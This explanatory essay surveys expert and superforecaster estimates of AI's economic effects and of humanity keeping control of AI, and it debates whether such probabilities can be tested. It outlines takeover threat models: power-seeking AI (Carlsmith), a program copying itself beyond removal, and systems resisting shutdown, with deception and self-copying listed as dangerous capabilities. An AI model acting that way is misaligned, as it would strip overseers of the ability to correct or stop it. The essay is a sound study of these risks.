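| Beth | 10% | 8% | 2.6% |
| Chen | 50% | 8% | 5.0% |
| Dora | 50% | 3% | 2.5% |

Ahmed and Beth disagree only about AI, so better evidence about its progress could settle their argument. Chen and Dora would still disagree even if AI progress proved rapid, because their argument is only about the economy.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match in 2030, which avoids confusing votes with probabilities. They also forecast growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then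 for each scenario.

For American economic growth over the five years to 2030, the economists' answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall forecast. Medians don't have to combine this way, but the match suggests that the group was fairly consistent. The pace of AI progress also makes little difference to these forecasts. If the chance of rapid progress were 50%, and the other two scenarios kept their relative proportions, the weighted forecast would rise only to 2.8%.

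Individuals were less consistent than the group. Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to one and that the conditional forecasts agreed with the overall forecast, and invited people to correct any contradictions. But when the researchers fitted a curve to each economist's answers, between 11% and 21% of the results were impossible, depending on the question. The shape of the curves, rather than the economists' reasoning, may explain some of these.

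Karger and colleagues then divided the total variation in the growth forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variation in forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

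Forecasters therefore disagreed far more about the effects of AI than about how capable it would become. The same was true for employment and inequality, and for forecasts for 2050. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over AI's future capabilities.

The result depends partly on how the scenarios are defined. Each one combines progress in research, programming and robotics. If one economist imagines rapid progress with excellent robots and another imagines it with poor ones, the calculation counts the difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations showed that people mostly read the scenarios in similar ways. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which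 of the two will happen isn't counted as disagreement about AI. But the growth forecasts for those scenarios are so close that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

A more serious concern is that the sample may include few people who expect the most extreme progress, the group Cunningham's argument is largely about. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and the final sample is about 2.5% of that number. The survey also prominently displayed historical data, which could have kept the forecasts close to past growth rates. If progress is rapid, AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s and economists expected 3.5%, but no group's median forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers consider possible.

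Most of the uncertainty about growth would remain even if the economists agreed completely, because each of them is unsure what would happen within any given scenario. They were least sure about the rapid scenario, where the spread of their growth forecasts for 2030 was a third wider than in their overall forecasts.

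## What experts say about the chance of keeping AI under human control

Most surveys about the dangers of AI ask how likely the worst outcomes are, such as human extinction. The answers don't show how likely experts think humans are to keep control, because people can lose control of AI without a catastrophe, and AI can also cause one while still under human control. Experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% could therefore put the chance of humans keeping control above or below 90%.

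### What "control" can mean

The claim that humans will retain control of AI could mean at least four things:

- Humanity survives.
- People do not permanently lose the power to shape their own future.
- People can still correct, restrict or shut down the most capable AI systems.
- People still make most of the important decisions.

People could have one of these kinds of control without another. A government might be able to shut down every AI system in the country but still let AI set taxes, prison sentences and military plans because the results are better. It would have the third kind of control without the fourth. Or a program might copy itself so widely that nobody can remove it, while people go on running their countries as before.

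*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, which it defines as a lasting loss of meaningful influence and of the means to restore it. Disempowerment could happen without a sudden disaster if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. A survey question about mass deaths does not cover this possibility.

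Suppose an expert gives the following probabilities for this century:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | 4% | 70% | 74% |
| People lose control of AI | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the chance of control at 74%. Her 10% includes 4% for disasters that people cause with AI they fully control, such as terrorists designing a virus, which leaves 6% for catastrophes in which people lose control. She gives another 20% to a gradual loss of control in which nobody dies, so her total chance of losing control is 26%. Another expert could also answer 10% for catastrophe and put the chance of control anywhere from zero to 100%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the chance of control could be at most 90%, because extinction rules out control.

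### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has collected the longest series of answers. In 2016 it asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence had arrived and to estimate the chances of five long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction) was 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The five medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because each was taken from a separate set of answers.

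Later surveys included a more direct question about the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers in 2023. The question sets no time frame. It also combines two outcomes, so a researcher who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of disempowerment gives the same answer as one who sees the reverse.

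In 2023, AI Impacts asked three versions of its question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for the third, which specified human inability to control future AI systems as the cause. The third version is the closest to the question of control, but it excludes any loss of control that people survive and later reverse.

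The higher median for the narrower question is also odd, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome. Different researchers answered each wording, so none of them contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have reminded them of a real danger or just given them a more vivid story, as it may have for the analysts who were asked about an invasion of Poland.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%.

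The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the latest survey, 51% did, with three wordings combined. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose 7% or 8%. Suppose 52 researchers in 100 answer 5% and 48 answer 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If three of the 52 switch to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

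The answers also varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Researchers who give a high probability of disaster may still be optimistic overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of this group saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Researchers also worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the latest survey, according to Portfolio, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as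 their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

In December 2024, 34% of researchers surveyed wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, and 34% wanted it to develop more slowly. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the results don't show how much opinion has changed.

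### How much depends on who answers

Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend such events are likely to be worried already. The organisers also added the condition that AI development would be "unimpeded", which could have raised the answers.

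Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, and some of them are very worried. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. This is one person's view, but it is much more alarming than the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, which has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

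AI systems give similar figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question, with 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The similarity is poor evidence that the researchers are right, because the models probably learned from text that discusses the same surveys. The narrow range more likely reflects similar training data than certainty.

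### A question about everyday decisions

Elon University and the Pew Research Center came closer to asking about control itself. In a canvass published in February 2023, they asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

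These percentages are the shares of experts who gave each answer, not probabilities. Suppose the 56% who said no each put the chance of easy control at 45%, and the 44% who said yes each put it at 95%. The average estimate would be 67%, even though most of the experts said no.

The question is also about a mild kind of control. A bank customer who cannot challenge an automated loan decision has lost control in this sense, even if the bank can switch the system off in a minute. People might also stop using the controls they need, even if designers provide them all. The experts were not a random sample, and they answered in summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

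### Experts and superforecasters still disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the same year, used more precise definitions. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

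The two groups disagreed most about AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, reports that the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, despite the rewards for persuasive arguments.

Participants have suggested several reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the specialists he dealt with. Another participant doubted that people could settle such complex questions through written comments alone.

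The groups also differed in ways that had little to do with evidence about AI. About 42% of the specialists, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave danger. People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

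Superforecasters later proved too cautious about AI progress, but that does little to settle their disagreement with the specialists, since the two groups had made similar forecasts for AI test scores in 2030. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose only to 1%, still a third of the specialists' figure. Most of the gap seems to be about what advanced AI would do, which better test scores reveal little about. McCluskey partly disagreed, guessing that about half of the dispute was over how powerful AI would become this century, which a question about AGI may not capture.

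### The June 2026 panel

The same institute put similar questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of the population within five years:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
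|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under the other two scenarios, the scenario probabilities from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues give an overall risk of about 3–7% by 2100. This estimate is rough because it combines one group's medians with another group's average probabilities.

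Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters disagreed more about whether such an event could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Some expected early disasters to prompt protective laws first.

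On a question more directly about control, both groups saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a block would show that a government was willing to restrict AI, but not that it could restrain a system that resisted.

The other question was whether at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert put the chance at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. The rulers of a country that became authoritarian might completely control its AI systems while everyone else lost their say. Whether humans would then have kept control depends on whether control by the rulers alone counts.

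### The Delphi survey of 272 experts

The highest short-term figures come from a three-round Delphi survey held in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated the risks in their own field, dividing 100% among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

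The experts first assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks. They then assumed "pragmatic" measures, meaning cost-effective ones. The average probabilities of a catastrophe included these:

| Source of the catastrophe | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
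| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, is the closest of these to a loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" is a broader category that covers skills such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a misaligned system, an accident or deliberate criminal use.

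The second column suggests that the experts think ordinary precautions could remove almost half of the risk. But Saeri and colleagues described those precautions only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The risks with the highest starting figures also had the most room to fall.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
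|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers in all | Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, control wording | Other researchers in the same survey | The same, caused by inability to control AI | None | Median 10% |
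| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in all | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Elon University and Pew, 2022 | 540 technology experts | AI designed for easy human control of most decisions | 2035 | 56% said no |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists; superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Medians 3%; 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists; superforecasters | Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | Medians 20%; 9% |
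| Panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Medians 62%; 70% |
| Delphi, late 2025 | Those of 272 experts who knew the field | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

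Three of the estimates are 10%, but each is for a different event. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the figure covers extinction or disempowerment at any time. In the 2023 control wording, it covers only cases caused by inability to control AI. The panel's 10% is for mass deaths by 2100 in a world of rapid progress. The match is a coincidence, so it does not mean that the researchers and the panel agree.

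None of the answers gives the probability that people will still be able to shut down the most capable systems and make the major decisions. The AI Impacts question about control counts a loss of control only if the result is permanent and terrible. The Elon canvass question doesn't mention terrible results, but it covers only design and everyday decisions.

### Checking the figures against each other

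Experts in the Delphi survey gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new measures. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, which leaves about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by then.

The 2026 panel's answers look very different. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The superforecasters' answers imply about 18%.

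The panel's probability should be higher than the one calculated from the Delphi survey. Any AI disaster that kills a million people also meets the panel's threshold of 50 deaths, and both surveys use the same threshold for financial damage. Yet the Delphi figure is five times as high as the panel's.

Most of that difference comes from treating the risks as independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this and say the outcomes are probably correlated. They did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. The categories also overlap. If a company racing its rivals releases a system that helps someone build a biological weapon, the result could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were really six separate dangers, each counted three times, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall to 47%.

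The risks may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful by 2030. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none will. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%. A weaker shared cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by less. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a dangerous world in which each risk has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a 5% chance otherwise. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 68%.

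| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 85% |
| Weakly linked by a shared cause | 68% |
| Six dangers, each counted three times | 47% |
| Strongly linked by a shared cause | 25% |

Overlap between the risks cannot explain the whole gap. However closely the risks are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5%. The panel's estimate was 16%, so something else must account for the remaining difference of about six points.

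Differences in definition could easily explain the six-point gap between the two surveys. The Delphi experts could count the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe even if nobody died, whereas the panel's question was only about deaths and damage. They could also count losses that build up slowly. For example, AI could cost workers a hundred billion dollars in lost wages, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, over five years without any single "event". If such cases accounted for six of the Delphi survey's 21.5 points, the two surveys would agree. The published figures don't show how many points came from these cases, and Saeri and colleagues say that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and neglected others.

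The Delphi figures are also means, while the panel's are medians. If ten experts answer 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 60 and 86%, their mean is 21.5% but their median is 7.5%. A few very worried experts could produce all of the remaining gap, even if both surveys had used the same definition. The Delphi experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than others.

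The number of deaths required matters even more when comparing the Delphi survey with forecasts of global catastrophe. The panel's median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030, even after rapid progress. That is over 800 million deaths, while a million was enough in the Delphi survey.

Even the panel's 16% is weak evidence about human control of AI, because the forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and from cyberattacks. An error that blacks out a city could kill 50 people, and the operators might still be able to switch the AI off the same day.

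## Whether those probabilities can be tested

Researchers could score old forecasts of wind costs and coding tests because the forecast dates had passed and anyone could look up the results. An estimate of a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI is much harder to score.

Nobody can test an estimate of the probability that humans will lose control of AI against past cases, because no AI system more capable than humanity has existed. People can check the calibration of rain forecasts over many days, but this forecast will have only one outcome, and either outcome is compatible with a probability of 10%.

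The outcome also depends on how people respond to the forecast. The highest figures in the 2025 Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues apply only if nobody takes new measures against AI risks. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is intolerable and would normally make countermeasures compulsory, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If governments followed those frameworks, that condition would not be met, and nobody could say in 2030 whether the experts had been right.

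The usual way to fix a vague forecast is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)*, a column on people's personal estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, that waiting doesn't work well if the event is the death of everyone. Scoring such forecasts also gives forecasters a bad incentive. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said zero gets a perfect 0. Forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, so zero is always the best-scoring answer, whatever the forecaster believes. Forecasts of a loss of control that people survive would be easier to score, though people might disagree about whether it had happened.

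### How little a quiet period shows

Suppose Lena puts the chance of an AI catastrophe during some period at 1% and Marco puts it at 10%. The period ends without one. Lena had given that result a 99% chance and Marco 90%, so it favours her estimate by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90). A reader who began by thinking either estimate equally likely to be the better one should now put the chance that it is Lena's at about 52%.

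The reader would need about 32 independent quiet periods to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Lena's favour, since each one multiplies the odds by 1.1. Lena and Marco could also forecast 31 other kinds of disaster, such as pandemics and nuclear wars, but if none of those happened, it would mainly show that Marco is too gloomy in general. A single catastrophe, by contrast, would favour Marco by ten to one, which would move a reader from even odds to 91% confidence in his forecast.

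Long deadlines make the test even weaker. In the second row of the next table, the forecasts run from 2026 to 2100, and each person spreads the risk evenly over those years.

| Forecasts | What happens | Factor in favour of the lower forecast | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% for one period | The period passes quietly | 1.10 | 52% |
| 1% and 10% by 2100 | Ten quiet years | 1.01 | 50.3% |
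| 1% and 20% within a year | A quiet year | 1.24 | 55% |

The 20% in the last row comes from a November 2026 post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026). He wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of related damage such as a major war. One quiet year would be only slight evidence against him. But if he repeated the forecast every year for 15 years and nothing happened, the evidence would favor a rival who always said 1% by more than 20 to 1. Short-term forecasts that people renew are therefore much easier to test than a single forecast for 2100.

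If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that could also help test the Delphi survey. Its answers could imply a 25% or an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by then, depending on how closely the risks are linked. If none happened, the odds that the experts were right, rather than a sceptic who said 5%, would fall by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 6.3 in the second.

### Whether accuracy on other questions helps

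The Forecasting Research Institute tried an indirect test using its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It checked whether the people who had been most accurate on the 38 resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results therefore do not support trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI on the grounds that they forecast well in general, or the specialists' 3% on the grounds that AI progress surprised them less.

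The tournament's results don't rule out a link between forecasting skill and good judgment about AI risk. Scores on 38 questions over three years depend heavily on luck, which makes real correlations harder to detect. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 30% of the variation in the scores, and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about AI risk is 0.25. The expected correlation between scores and beliefs would then be about 0.25 × √0.3 = 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so this one would fall short more often than not.

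When the next group of questions closes in 2030, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks. Even a clear result would not establish whether skill at forecasting hydrogen prices carries over to a question about superhuman AI.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these estimates at all. They reason that a government that restricts what people may do must justify the restriction to those it burdens, and that a forecaster's estimate cannot serve as justification unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

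Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

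An estimate can also come from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones, even though nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the risk depends on inventions and governments as well as physics.

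A reader commenting under the essay raised another difference. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, and climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy. But AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, or what risk a new measure should be compared with.

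Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can offer only personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), where she says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The spread shows that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are, so the argument also depends on there being no way to tell who is right.

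### Overestimates that nobody would notice

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks without being found out. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A scorer would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

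The number is so large because only one event in a hundred in this test has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the other 99 obscures the difference between the forecasters. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all were about rare events. Larger exaggerations would take fewer questions to detect. If one person gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens, the odds favour the second person by about 20 to 1.

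Researchers could therefore detect exaggeration in principle, but nobody has 300 independent questions about human extinction from AI. Testing a forecaster on other rare disasters could show that she routinely overestimates small risks, but not whether her estimate for AI is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both reasons are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor decline to weigh possible causes of underestimation in the same way, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

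Another of their arguments is weaker. They think someone who is unsure should rationally report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero if the event happens. But the best report under that score is the mean of the range, as their own footnote says. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 20%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. This is far above the 0.1% she considers most likely, but it is not an exaggeration, because about 2% of many such cases would end in disaster.

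In September 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction. They say that the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024, although politicians and the public now give them far more attention. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They object to estimates of existential risk because, unlike almost every other numerical forecast people meet, these do not come from a validated method.

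### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A common reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. The rule is worth the cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that debates about AI policy already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but that participants rarely state their starting assumptions.

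Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, and do some good even if the danger from AI is negligible. Better protection against hackers is one plausible example, and officials can adopt it without agreeing on a probability. But this doesn't settle what to do about burdensome restrictions, which may be worthwhile only if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development and say that it would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about a risk that they say nobody can estimate. Another reader of the essay objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should work out well in that case too.

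The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that people who dismiss the danger must defend either the claim that the risk is negligible or the claim that we should ignore it even though it isn't.

Karger also argues that people can use numbers to see what they disagree about. After the tournament, his institute brought together 22 people with extreme views. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Yet the two groups nearly agreed on how likely AI was to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by then, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which would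 have been hard to notice if both groups had only called the risk "serious" or "remote".

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving a unique event a probability can make sense, and that better evidence might one day support estimates of AI risk. Karger admits that researchers do not know how to get reliable estimates of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He also sees less evidence so far that policymakers benefit from outsiders' subjective forecasts, especially those without explanations.

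The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. Both want forecasters to explain their reasoning, and neither claims that anyone has validated the figures. Lohn (2026) takes a position between them in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can express uncertainty without asking for a probability.

### Taking an estimate apart

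Even if nobody can test the final figure, people can examine the argument behind it. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for worrying about power-seeking AI into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
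| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
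| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The first five claims together describe a permanent loss of control, which has a 5.4% chance under his original figures.

A critic can now say which step she rejects and why. An engineer may have good evidence about the third claim but none about the fifth, and a specialist in government may be better able to judge whether institutions could contain the damage. Some of the steps can also be tested long before 2070. If companies build such systems, the first two claims will have come true, and the total will rise to about 10%.

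The remaining uncertainty would then be in the last four claims, especially the third, fourth and fifth, which are much harder to check. Dividing the argument also doesn't improve the individual guesses, and their errors multiply. For example, lowering all six probabilities by a quarter cuts the total from 5% to 0.9%. The list covers only one route to disaster, so the total risk from AI could be higher even if every figure is right. Dividing the argument this way is more useful for locating a disagreement than for producing a number that a government should adopt.

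### Scoring people on each other's answers

Organisers who cannot wait until 2100 can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In theory, if everyone studies the question carefully, each person's best guess about the others' answers is their own best estimate of the truth. Researchers tried the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

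Narayanan and Kapoor think the method is much less suitable for AI risk. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers. The first assumption may fail if there is little evidence to study, and the second may fail because organisers have published the medians from earlier surveys. Suppose Marco believes the risk is 10% but expects the others' median to be 1%. He earns the most by predicting 1%. The organisers can ask for his own view separately, but the method does not reward him for getting that right.

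*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 specialists on another speculative subject, computers capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 50% chance that such computers would exist by 2050. The AI experts in the group reportedly guessed that the median would be 32%.

The 18-point error shows that participants misjudged their colleagues, but not whether 32%, 50% or some other figure is closest to the truth. Participants may have been thinking of typical researchers, while Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds likely or important. If the survey were repeated, participants could look up the 50% figure and guess much more accurately without having learned anything more about computers.

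### Events that might come first

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that are more likely if a disaster is coming. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, which may help them estimate the risk of larger ones. This resembles the method for asteroids, except that nobody knows how the frequency of AI disasters changes with their size. A series of power cuts caused by software errors might provide very little evidence about whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off.

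AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions cheaply, which would help show whether they overestimate the probability of rare events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions. A good record on next month's events also would not necessarily carry over to unprecedented ones.

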